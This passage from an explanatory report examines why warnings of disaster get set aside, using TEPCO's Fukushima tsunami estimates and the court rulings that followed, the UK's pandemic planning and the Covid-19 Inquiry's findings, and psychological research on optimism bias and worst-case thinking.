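The government's estimate is too high for this purpose, because not every such earthquake would have flooded the site. TEPCO's two analyses estimated the chance of a 10-metre wave at reactor 4, using a method that was still under development. Waiting before building a wall was defensible on TEPCO's figures, but on the government's it was defensible only if fewer than about a third of such earthquakes would have caused the disaster.

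Waiting is harder to justify for cheaper protection. If watertight doors and batteries on higher ground had cost 1 billion yen and would have worked, waiting would have saved only half a billion on average, and would have been a mistake at any yearly probability above about 1 in 80,000. The staff paper had mentioned interim measures, yet the High Court found that in March 2011 the plant had no protection against a wave higher than its 10-metre ground. The serious failure was letting the study delay the cheap measures along with the expensive ones.

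### What other plants did

Popular accounts often contrast Fukushima with Onagawa, a plant farther north. Onagawa was safer because its operator, Tohoku Electric, had built it on high ground, as a TEPCO engineer pointed out at the February 2009 meeting. This was good planning, but not a response to the 2002 assessment. In 2008 Tohoku Electric was preparing to argue that operators did not have to plan for the earthquake the assessment described.

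Tokai No. 2 is a better comparison, since Japan Atomic Power worked from the same assessment. Using the 1896 earthquake as the model, its engineers calculated a wave of 12.24 metres above their own port datum, enough to flood the site. They already planned to build a bank with spoil from other groundworks. Its top would be just over 10 metres above the same datum, high enough to stop the wave from a repeat of the 1677 earthquake. For the higher wave, they added watertight doors, shutters and low barriers at the buildings. The work began in December 2008 and was finished by September 2009.

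The High Court played down this example. The company had not worked out what forces the doors must withstand, and the court did not regard them as adequate waterproofing. The company was not acting on a belief that a disaster was near, but it still took partial precautions, and it finished them in less time than TEPCO had set aside for its study. Similar doors would have given Fukushima some protection, but they might not have saved it, since the calculated flood there was nearly 6 metres deep in places.

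### What the courts required

In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented. The commission judged the company and its regulators together, and did not have to establish that any one person was legally at fault. The courts that had to decide whether individuals were legally at fault disagreed.

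In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022), in a case shareholders had brought on its behalf. The court asked whether the executives could have recognised that a tsunami might cause a severe accident, and whether ordering protective works would very probably have prevented it. It cleared a fifth executive, whose failure to act dated only from July 2010, because works ordered then might have come too late.

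In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, whom CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* identifies as Ichiro Takekuro. Because this was a criminal case, the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the two men could have foreseen a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres. The prosecution had not shown that any works could have been finished in time, which left shutting down the plant as the only measure that could have prevented the accident. The lower courts had reasoned that such a drastic step required stronger grounds for expecting a wave.

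The Tokyo High Court cancelled the 13.32 trillion yen award that June. Although this was a civil case, the court also weighed the warning against a shutdown. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants generated the equivalent of about 23% of the electricity its region used, and fuel for replacement power would have cost more than ten times as much. The court therefore required evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the supply and price of electricity. It held that an assessment with a C grade and divided experts was not enough. It added that nobody involved, including the engineers who wanted the wall, had felt the danger was pressing. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reported that the shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court.

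Much of the disagreement between the two civil courts is about *C*. A shutdown is about the most expensive precaution, so it takes the highest probability to justify one. The High Court refused to consider works at a running plant, reasoning that a wave foreseeable enough to create a duty might arrive before the works were finished. This reasoning excludes risks that are too small to justify a shutdown but large enough to justify better doors. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 might be such a risk, since it comes to 0.02% over two years of building work and 0.3% over 30 years.

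Still, judges can reasonably ask for more evidence before imposing ruinous damages on four people than a board should need before buying watertight doors. The judgment settles what the law could demand of the executives, not whether they planned well. The High Court wrote that, after the accident, directors of nuclear companies should face a stricter duty.

The Japanese state has escaped liability on different grounds. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ruled that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident, 张 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. The court ordered TEPCO, which is liable for nuclear damage regardless of fault, to pay some of the 221 evacuees a total of about 90 million yen. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

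One Supreme Court judge, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution had overlooked a better case. In a separate opinion, he argued that TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result to the government promptly. The government could then have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until TEPCO complied with the order, so all the threatened reactors might have been idle by March 2011. Kusano conceded that the government might not have issued such an order, and the regulator's passivity in 2002 gives some reason to doubt that it would have. But TEPCO could have reported the result with almost no effort, even if it did not believe such a wave would come.

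## Why did the United Kingdom plan for the wrong pandemic and then lose a month?

From 2005 until Covid-19, British officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk in their national risk assessments. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

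### One worst case for each risk

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the assessments, grouped risks and chose a single reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each group. According to the Inquiry's figures, the scenarios for influenza and for other new diseases changed little over the last three assessments before Covid-19.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
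|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials had assumed a deadlier disease than Covid-19 and had vastly underestimated how far a new disease other than influenza could spread. In the influenza scenario, half the population falls ill, and the number of deaths implies that about 2.5% of patients die. In the 2019 scenario for other diseases, about 10% of patients die, but only 2,000 people fall ill. Covid-19 killed roughly 1% of the people it infected and eventually reached most of the population.

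Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to write multiple pandemic scenarios. The idea was to use good scenarios to identify the capabilities the country needed, then adapt them quickly to whatever happened. This can work if the chosen scenarios require the same capabilities as the ones left out. But the influenza planners did not expect to stop the disease by tracing patients' contacts, and the planners for other diseases expected to trace the contacts of only 2,000 patients, so neither scenario gave anyone a reason to build a tracing system for millions.

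### What people took "reasonable" to mean

Officials had already seen how easily people misread such scenarios. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, they released planning assumptions with a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. England's chief medical officer carefully explained that this was a figure to plan against, but people came to believe the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. By March 2010, the virus had killed 457 people in the United Kingdom.

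*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the response, criticised both the term "reasonable worst case" and the method behind it. "Reasonable" suggests that the outcome is fairly likely, when it is usually very unlikely. Some of the people Hine interviewed also objected to choosing the most pessimistic value for every parameter, because the combination is much less likely than any one of those values. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that half the population falls ill, and an unrelated one-in-ten chance that 2.5% of patients die, the chance of both is one in a hundred.

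Hine recommended that officials reconsider the term and review how they calculated the scenarios. In later planning guidance (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), officials conceded that people had not understood "reasonable" well in 2009, but they kept the term and continued to combine pessimistic values. In the influenza papers for the 2016 assessment (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), they wrote that high rates of illness and death were unlikely to occur together, but for national planning they still used the figure of 750,000 deaths, which assumed both.

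Ministers could also misread the probability. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, an official's briefing note put the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% and, in the same sentence, gave a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from counting the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century, which killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the United Kingdom, according to the Inquiry. The yearly chance of a pandemic that killed 750,000 was therefore probably well below 3%, but a new minister could easily have read 3% as the chance of that many deaths.

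### How SARS became the model

The figure of 200 deaths in the other scenario came from SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. The United Kingdom had only four cases and no deaths, so 200 deaths might well have looked pessimistic to a British official.

The scenario rested on February 2013 advice from the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the Department of Health. The committee described an outbreak of this kind as "likely" and "probable", but cautioned that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department then used the probable outbreak as its worst case. The Inquiry called relying on SARS alone a significant error.

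SARS was a poor guide because few people carried it without symptoms, which makes an outbreak easier to trace and contain. In the 2019 scenario, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the disease under control. No scenario included a coronavirus that spread through people who felt well, which basic contact tracing might not have controlled. Officials planned as if any new disease would be either influenza, which could cause a pandemic, or something that contact tracing would stop.

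The Inquiry disagreed with the several witnesses and government departments that described Covid-19 as a black swan, citing the earlier coronavirus outbreaks of SARS and MERS. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on infectious disease, called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. The "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which is on the Inquiry's list of past pandemics and killed about 132,000 people in the United Kingdom, may also have been caused by a coronavirus. Like the old floods on the Ahr, it was too long ago to influence officials' planning scenario, which they had based on one recent outbreak.

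Whitworth and his colleague Charlotte Hammer thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown pathogen on this scale, and the Inquiry agreed. It also accepted that influenza was and still is the greatest single pandemic risk. But it objected that officials had prepared only for influenza. The 2022 assessment added more general pandemic scenarios.

### Deaths that planners took as given

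The Inquiry found five flaws in the assessments, including reliance on a single scenario. Another was that planners treated the illness and death in the influenza scenario as inevitable. They had left the effects of any response out of the figures because they thought those effects would depend on the virus and be hard to predict.

This is a sensible way to estimate how much is at stake, but to decide what to buy under the cost-loss rule, planners also need to estimate how much of the loss each measure would prevent. Without that estimate, they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer from 2019, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

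Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, shows the same priorities. According to *Annex B*, the UK government's report on the exercise, organisers set it in the seventh week of the response to a pandemic that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. Participants considered whether they could keep working at the peak. The exercise therefore left out the earlier weeks, when a government might try to prevent that peak.

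Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly effectively for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for deciding how to prevent them. He raised the problem twice more with Cabinet Office officials in 2014, and told the Inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 a board overseeing the next assessment called it "admirable" to support decisions about prevention, as long as this did not reduce "the agility of the document".

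The Inquiry also found too little connection between assessing a risk and preparing for it. From 2008 to 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for this plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. It instead received an interim SARS plan that the Health Protection Agency had written in 2003, and a 2014 plan for MERS that Public Health England had meant only for its own staff.

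Even for influenza, the UK did not plan fully for its worst case. Hine had told ministers in 2010 that they would need to consider whether to pay for the capacity to cope with all 750,000 deaths. Yet the 2016 papers advised local planners to prepare for up to 300,000. There was a case for the lower figure, because 750,000 deaths were so unlikely. But anyone who saw 750,000 in the national assessment might have assumed that hospitals and mortuaries were ready for that many deaths.

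The other two flaws concerned harm that the scenarios left out. Officials mostly assessed emergencies one at a time, without working out how one might set off another or what damage the response might do. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, raised the links between risks with Hammond in July 2019, and she agreed to explore them, but the pandemic began before that happened. Planners also defined vulnerable people too narrowly, usually by medical condition, and gave little thought to poverty or other social disadvantages.

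The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland might have caught some of these mistakes, but they followed the same method, so all four of the United Kingdom's governments relied on a single analysis. For the Scottish assessment of 2018, officials essentially replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones.

### February 2020

In the first half of February 2020, officials were using a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would catch the new coronavirus and half of those would have symptoms, according to *COVID*, an academic commentary on Britain's preparedness. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on the Inquiry's second report, Hallett found that all four governments knew the 80% figure and knew that it meant a very significant loss of life. She called February "a lost month".

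Eighty per cent of the population was about 52 million people, so if 1% of them died, there would be more than 500,000 deaths. A minister who gave this outcome only a one-in-ten chance should still have counted it as an average loss of over 50,000 lives. That risk would easily have justified expanding testing rapidly and planning possible restrictions in detail, though it would not by itself have justified closing the country in February.

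This did not happen partly because ministers believed existing plans would cover the emergency. Hallett found that the four governments had relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared. The Inquiry blamed Hancock for giving unjustified assurances and Chris Wormald, the top official in the health department, for failing to correct them, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The figures may have made the assurances more believable. If 80% of people caught the virus and half of them had symptoms, 40% of the population would fall ill, which was less than the 50% in the influenza scenario. Someone who trusted the influenza plan could have concluded that it covered an outbreak of this size.

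Officials also planned for the worst case on paper. In a government briefing from early 2020, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they reported working through the key decisions ministers might face in a reasonable worst case and described a communications strategy to "reassure people that the Government is prepared". They were right to work through decisions in advance, but Hallett found that none of the governments had properly planned for a lockdown or for how to lift one.

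The danger also seemed remote. On 5 February, ministers at the government's emergency committee heard that it might still be possible to contain the virus within China. The next day Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, messaged colleagues that Vallance thought it was "probably out of control now and will sweep the world". Britain had few confirmed infections, but according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, limited testing and poor surveillance kept decision-makers from seeing how far the virus had spread. The Inquiry also found, the BBC reported, that Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. He preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic, which the Inquiry judged to be the wrong approach.

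Hine had described two ways to respond before anyone knows how bad a pandemic will be. Ministers can commit resources as if the worst case were coming, or they can work from the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted them to choose deliberately. The second approach takes fewer resources, but a government can use it safely only if it has good testing. In February 2020 the governments were in effect taking the second approach without being able to watch events closely enough.

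### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

By 13 March it was clear that the country had several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government advised people to keep their distance and isolate on 16 March, and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. Hallett stated that, on the evidence, locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave (up to 1 July 2020) by 48%, or about 23,000. This implies that the week's delay nearly doubled deaths in that wave, which is possible when infections are growing exponentially.

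The estimate comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the presentation, because nobody can observe a lockdown that did not happen, and a modeller has to assume how people would have behaved with and without it. Hallett herself said only that the evidence "suggests" the reduction, but according to Johnston the full report stated what an earlier lockdown "would have" achieved.

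The estimate also stops in July 2020. Some people protected by an earlier lockdown might have caught the virus in the second wave, before they could get a vaccine, so the number of lives saved over the whole pandemic could be smaller. These are good reasons to distrust the precise figure, but much weaker reasons to doubt that acting earlier, when fewer people were infected, would have reduced deaths in the first wave.

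### Did the worst case have too much influence?

Some critics of the lockdown draw the opposite lesson from 2020. They argue that worst-case modelling frightened ministers into imposing a drastic measure having barely considered its harms.

Hine's review partly supports the worry about the models. In 2009 ministers and officials trusted them greatly because they produced clear numbers and seemed scientifically robust. But in the early weeks nobody knew how many people had caught the virus without falling seriously ill, so modellers could not work out what share of patients would die. Hine reminded ministers that modellers are not "court astrologers", and heard complaints that modelling had crowded out the views of doctors and public health staff dealing with actual cases.

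The evidence that officials neglected the harms of lockdown is even stronger. Officials acknowledged in 2022 that the country's pandemic risk assessments did not fully cover the risks of such measures, even though lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Hallett accepted that the lockdowns had disrupted childhood, delayed the diagnosis of other diseases, worsened inequality and damaged people's mental health. She also found that none of the four governments had examined the wider effects seriously enough.

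But the Inquiry rejected criticism of the decision to impose a lockdown on 23 March. By then, Hallett argued, the governments had clear and compelling advice that deaths would otherwise reach an unacceptable level, and they had no choice only because of their own earlier failures. That advice also depended on models, but it was better founded than the early swine flu figures because officials could see that infections were widespread and that hospitals were at risk of being overwhelmed. The number of people who died despite lockdowns and vaccines also makes it hard to argue that the danger existed only in the models.

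A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) urged it to judge ministers on what they knew at the time. By that standard, the lockdown is easier to defend than the inaction of February, when the governments already knew the worst case and still had less drastic options. Hallett thought that if they had brought in the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter and "conceivably" unnecessary. Nobody can prove this either, but it gives anyone who thinks the lockdown did too much harm good reason to wish that ministers had taken the worst case more seriously in February.

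## Why do people find bad outcomes less plausible than good ones?

In February 2020 all four British governments knew that most of the population might catch the new coronavirus, but they did little to prepare. Having to imagine a worst case in detail may not make decision-makers take it more seriously. When psychologists had students do this for their coursework, it didn't change what the students expected.

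### Writing down the bad scenario

In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked 81 undergraduates to choose an assignment due within three weeks and describe how they would complete it. Some had to write a best-case account, some a worst-case account, and some a realistic one. Each student then gave the date they would finish if events followed the account and the date they really expected to finish. The table gives the average dates, in days before the deadline.

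| | Realistic | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Plausibility, rated by the writer from 0 to 10 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Date if the account came true | 1.4 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| Date really expected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Date actually finished | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Students who had just listed about six things that could go wrong expected to finish as early as everyone else. They found their own worst-case scenarios implausible, and outside raters agreed. Their doubt was reasonable, since it is unlikely that everything will go wrong at once. But students who wrote a scenario in which everything goes right rated its plausibility 7.4 out of 10, even though such a scenario is just as contrived.

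Milder scenarios had no more influence on students' predictions. In a second experiment, 107 students described how they would do an assignment, then supposed that it had not gone that way and wrote a second account, and then a third. The later accounts were more pessimistic than the first but far less extreme than the worst cases in the first experiment. The students rated the plausibility of the three accounts at 8.0, 4.9 and 3.0. Only the date from the first account helped to predict the date they finally gave, although the dates from the second and third were more accurate. A third experiment, with 99 students, ruled out the order of writing as the explanation. Students made much the same predictions whether they wrote the worst case first, wrote it last or wrote nothing.

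The fourth experiment varied pessimism and plausibility separately. Newby-Clark and colleagues told 98 students that they were studying how people detect exaggeration, and asked them to write a story about filing a tax return either four weeks early or on the day of the deadline. The events in the story had to be either highly likely or highly unlikely. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to file 19.5 days early, compared with 11.9 days for those who wrote an implausible one. Students who wrote a plausible pessimistic story expected to file 14.0 days early, compared with 15.8 days for those who wrote an implausible one, a difference well within chance.

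Other students then each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer would file. They predicted 21.6 days early after an optimistic story and 6.4 days early after a pessimistic one, so they did take bad scenarios into account when the tax return was somebody else's. This did not make their predictions more accurate. The writers of pessimistic stories actually filed about 13 days early, so their readers' predictions were about a week too late, and predictions based on optimistic stories were too early by a similar amount. The readers made these errors even though they had seen the instructions and knew that each story had been written to follow them.

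### What the experiments leave open

Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks. They acknowledge that their comparison is imperfect, because the writers also knew more about their own affairs than the readers did. They cite earlier studies of a presidential election and of graduates' job searches, in which imagining an unwelcome outcome did change people's forecasts. They attribute the difference to people's greater control over their own tasks. For example, a student whose computer fails can borrow a friend's, or at least expects to.

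Using a single date as the measure is also a problem, because a student with a one-in-five chance of being late should still name a date before the deadline as the best guess. In the first experiment nobody predicted missing the deadline and 20% missed it, but that does not by itself show that the students were too optimistic. A fairer test is whether about half of the students finished later than they had predicted. In the first four experiments 67%, 50%, 56% and 59% did, so the typical student was only moderately optimistic, although average completion times were later than predicted in all four. Nobody asked the students for their chance of missing the deadline, which is the number used in the cost-loss rule. Writing a worst case might have changed that estimate.

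### What people call realistic

Sjåstad and Van Bavel (2023), in *The Best-Case Heuristic*, looked for the same tendency outside coursework. In four experiments, 2,900 Americans predicted the best case, the worst case or what they considered the most realistic case for Covid-19, their romantic relationships and a presidential election. The realistic predictions were much closer to the best case than to the worst, among both conservatives and liberals. In the fourth experiment, each person made only one kind of prediction, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit another, and the realistic and best-case answers were practically identical.

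The psychologist Hal Hershfield's article *Why Do We Mispredict the Future?* (Avantis Investors, 2023) describes the explanation that Sjåstad and Van Bavel favour, which is that the best case comes to mind first and people report it instead of making the harder estimate they were supposed to make. This fits their finding that people took longer over worst cases. It also fits four earlier experiments by Sjåstad and Roy Baumeister, with 2,116 people in the United States and Norway, in which fast predictions were more optimistic than slow ones (Pedersen, 2020, *Fast optimism, slow realism?*). More time may not be enough to correct the bias, though, since the slow predictions were still too optimistic and TEPCO had nearly three years to consider its estimate of a 15.7-metre wave.

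Hershfield's suggestion of averaging the best and worst cases to get a better estimate would work poorly for disasters. In most years the realistic outcome for a flood-prone town is no flood, which is also the best case, and an official who says so is right. The official goes wrong if they then plan as though the most likely outcome were the only one. Halpern, Truog and Miller (2020), in *Cognitive Bias and Public Health Policy During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, accuse American leaders of a cruder mistake. They write that early models gave a best case, a worst case and a most likely case, and that many people acted as if the best case were the most likely one.

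### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

The evidence for wishful thinking, the obvious explanation for this, is weaker than most people would guess. In the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl, in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures cannot show that people expected a candidate to win because they wanted him to. What people knew about a candidate might have shaped both their preference and their expectation, or they might have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win.

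To isolate the effect of wanting an outcome, experimenters have to control which outcome people want. In 1951 the psychologist Marks had children draw from packs of cards, including one in which one card in ten had a picture. Almost half of the children expected to draw a picture card from that pack when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them one. The gap was much smaller in a later version with adults, who expected a picture card 61% of the time when it was desirable and 48% when it was undesirable, across all the packs.

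Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments on games of chance. When people had to say which outcome would occur, the odds of naming a given outcome were 2.26 times as high if they stood to gain from it. When they gave a probability or rated their confidence, the effect vanished (0.01 of a standard deviation). In more natural settings the effect was small, at 0.20 of a standard deviation, and the estimate came from only five samples. Someone who has to call a coin toss may as well pick the side they want, even if they think both sides are equally likely. So officials may well get a more wishful answer if they ask whether something will happen than if they ask how likely it is.

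Card games for small prizes are a weak test of how people think about their own deaths. But *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports an experiment in which people judged a bad outcome more probable (45.7%) than a neutral one (37.2%), and no less probable for themselves than for others. Disliking an outcome does not seem to be enough to make people think it unlikely. Believing that they could prevent it is a more likely explanation, and would also explain the students' judgments.

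### What comes to mind

People also misjudge dangers they have no wish to play down, because they estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex with the famous names.

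People can remember false alarms as easily as disasters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, blames some of the neglect in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 on residents' memories of officials urging precautions that proved unnecessary. Sunstein thinks that reminding people of real disasters is a good way to get them to take precautions, because what they remember affects how they respond to risk.

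People also tend to assume that no disaster will be worse than the worst one they remember. The essayist Nassim Taleb called this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet, who wrote that people believe the largest thing of any kind they have seen is the largest that exists. The geographer Robert Kates found the same habit when he interviewed people on American flood plains for a study published in 1962. He called them "prisoners of their experience" and found that their recent floods seemed to set the largest loss they thought worth worrying about.

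Simple arithmetic shows how unsafe that ceiling is. Suppose a record covers *n* years, that the years are independent, and that conditions do not change. The highest flood of the next *m* years and the past *n* taken together is equally likely to fall in any one of them. The chance that the record will be broken within *m* years is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m*).

Dutch engineers after 1916 treated 30 years of measurements as a ceiling, but the formula gives an even chance of a higher surge in the next 30 years. For the Ahr gauge, which had 74 years of measurements, it gives a 29% chance of a new record in 30 years. The formula does not give the size of the new record, which on the Ahr was four times the old one.

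### Very small probabilities

People find it hard to feel that a 1% risk lies somewhere between "no" and "maybe". In 1993 the economists McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people in a laboratory bid for insurance against unlikely losses of real money. At the lowest probabilities the bids fell into two groups, with some people offering nothing and others offering far more than the average loss. A population's average bid may therefore look sensible even when some people neglect the risk, others exaggerate it, and hardly anyone bids near the average.

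How people learn of a risk affects which error they make. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles, Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, and 83% took the certain loss. But 72% also preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5. Ordinary caution would explain only the first choice, while giving too much weight to the 1-in-1,000 chance explains both.

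In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read a description of a gamble with people who learned the odds by sampling its outcomes. Both groups chose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. The samplers typically made about 15 draws, split between the two options. Seven draws have a 48% chance of missing a 10% event, so many samplers never saw the large loss. Similarly, officials who learn about floods from a career on one river may never have seen a severe one.

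### Do experts and groups do better?

Fire commanders often have little time to think about possible worst cases. Claire Johnson, a psychologist at La Trobe University in Melbourne, studied how Australian commanders think about them, and Fire Australia's *Fire Planning Helped by Research* (2011) describes her three-part project. She first analysed 54 interviews with paid and volunteer firefighters, from crew leaders to incident controllers, held soon after fires that had gone smoothly. The questions didn't mention worst cases, but the firefighters brought up many unprompted. She then asked highly experienced commanders directly about worst cases in incidents that had stretched their skills. Finally, she discussed with eight fire agency staff how to train people to think about worst cases.

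Some firefighters imagine the worst without prompting, but they do so inconsistently, according to *How bushfire fighters think about worst-case scenarios*, a summary from Bushfire CRC, the research centre that supported the project. Veterans may still be better at this than novices, but experience doesn't guarantee it. Science in Public's *Preparing for the worst* adds that inquiries into the Canberra fires of 2003 and the Wangary fires in South Australia suggested that people underestimated the threat partly because they had failed to consider the worst. The inquiries are weaker evidence than the interviews, because they cover only fires that went badly.

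Some experts err in the other direction. *Are We Unduly Pessimistic About Democracy?*, a blog post on surveys of American political scientists, reports that specialists in democratic decline overestimated threats that other political scientists judged more accurately. People who find a danger urgent are more likely to specialize in it, so a panel of specialists may start out more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

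Newby-Clark and colleagues left open whether groups would behave like their students. In 2005 two of them, Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin, tested this with Deanna Messervey. Discussing a joint project made groups more optimistic about when they would finish, because they focused on how they would succeed. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, lists other habits that groups can share with individuals, such as considering too few hypotheses and repeating past choices regardless of current evidence. Sunstein adds that complacency spreads from person to person.

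Discussion can also help. In the Good Judgment Project, a long forecasting tournament, people forecast world events more accurately in teams than alone, and more accurately after training in the use of base rates. But the teams competed on accuracy and soon learned whether they had been right, while a committee that plans for a once-in-a-century flood gets no such feedback.

Findings about individuals also may not carry over to institutions because much of the research on optimism concerns people's own lives, while an official may be assessing a risk to the whole country. *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19* found that 66% of people in the United States, Britain and Germany thought the pandemic had done less economic harm to them than to their country. Many of them may have been right, since a recession can ruin a minority and spare the rest. But only 16% thought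 it had done less harm to their country's economy than to the world's. An official might therefore judge a new virus soberly and still be too optimistic about the department's own plan for dealing with it, which is more like a student's own assignment. That is roughly what happened in Britain, where ministers accepted the 80% figure and trusted the preparations.

### When people expect the worst

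The same people who ignore a distant danger may exaggerate it once it is close. In *Forsaking Optimism*, Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd describe a study in which students estimated their exam marks four times. A month before the exam, they guessed too high. They became more realistic after taking it, and just before the teacher handed back the papers, they guessed too low. Carroll and colleagues call this bracing for undesired outcomes, and think it partly protects people from disappointment.

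Bracing depends on how much the outcome would hurt as well as on timing. In another study from the same review, researchers told students about an invented medical condition for which 20% of students supposedly tested positive. Students who expected to take the test put their own chance above 20%, and raised it further as the test approached, but only if the condition had severe consequences. In a third study, students heard that a quarter of them would receive an unexpected bill for $78. Poorer students rated their own chance of being billed higher than richer students did. When students were told about a refund instead, both groups put their chance close to 25%.

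People tend to think a bad outcome is less likely when they believe they can control it. Researchers told people that they had an enzyme deficiency with a 50% chance of serious illness, and those who believed that medication could control the illness thought they were less likely to develop it. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a survey of more than 8,600 people during the pandemic, found that people rated their prospects more favorably relative to other people's for avoiding infection, which they thought they could largely control, than for how ill they would become, which they thought they could not. The difference in perceived control explained only part of the difference in optimism.

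People are therefore most likely to dismiss a worst case when it is far off, they have experienced nothing like it, and they think they could deal with it. They are most likely to exaggerate one when it is severe, easy to picture, apparently about to happen, and impossible for them to stop. Smith Dharmasaroja's 1998 warning produced both reactions. The villagers who fled expected a wave at once, but the officials deciding whether to pay for sirens had no date for the wave, and Thais had no memory of an earlier one.

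## What do organisations and politicians gain by setting a warning aside?

An official who judges a risk correctly may still be better off ignoring it. Suppose a minister expects to spend two years in office and accepts the experts' estimate that there is a 1% chance of a disastrous flood each year. Building a flood wall would require higher taxes, which would anger voters now. A flood without a wall would anger them twenty times as much, but it would hurt the minister only if it came within the two years. If we apply the cost-loss rule to popularity instead of money, the wall is worth building for the minister when the chance of a flood in that time is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The chance is about 2%, so the minister leaves the wall to a successor, who faces the same choice. But the town has about a 26% chance of a flood over the 30 years the wall would have lasted.

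The minister can't expect much credit for building the wall, either. Voters see the tax and the building site but not the damage prevented, and if the water never rises, the wall looks like a waste of money. Warning people can also bring blame. Thai forecasters feared this in 2004, when they hesitated to issue a warning that could harm tourism.

### What American voters reward

From 1985 to 2010, the American federal government spent 3% of its disaster money on preparedness and 97% on relief, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021). In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether voters encourage this by comparing federal disaster spending in each county with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. When relief in a county rose from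 $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They found no detectable gain in votes from preparedness spending.

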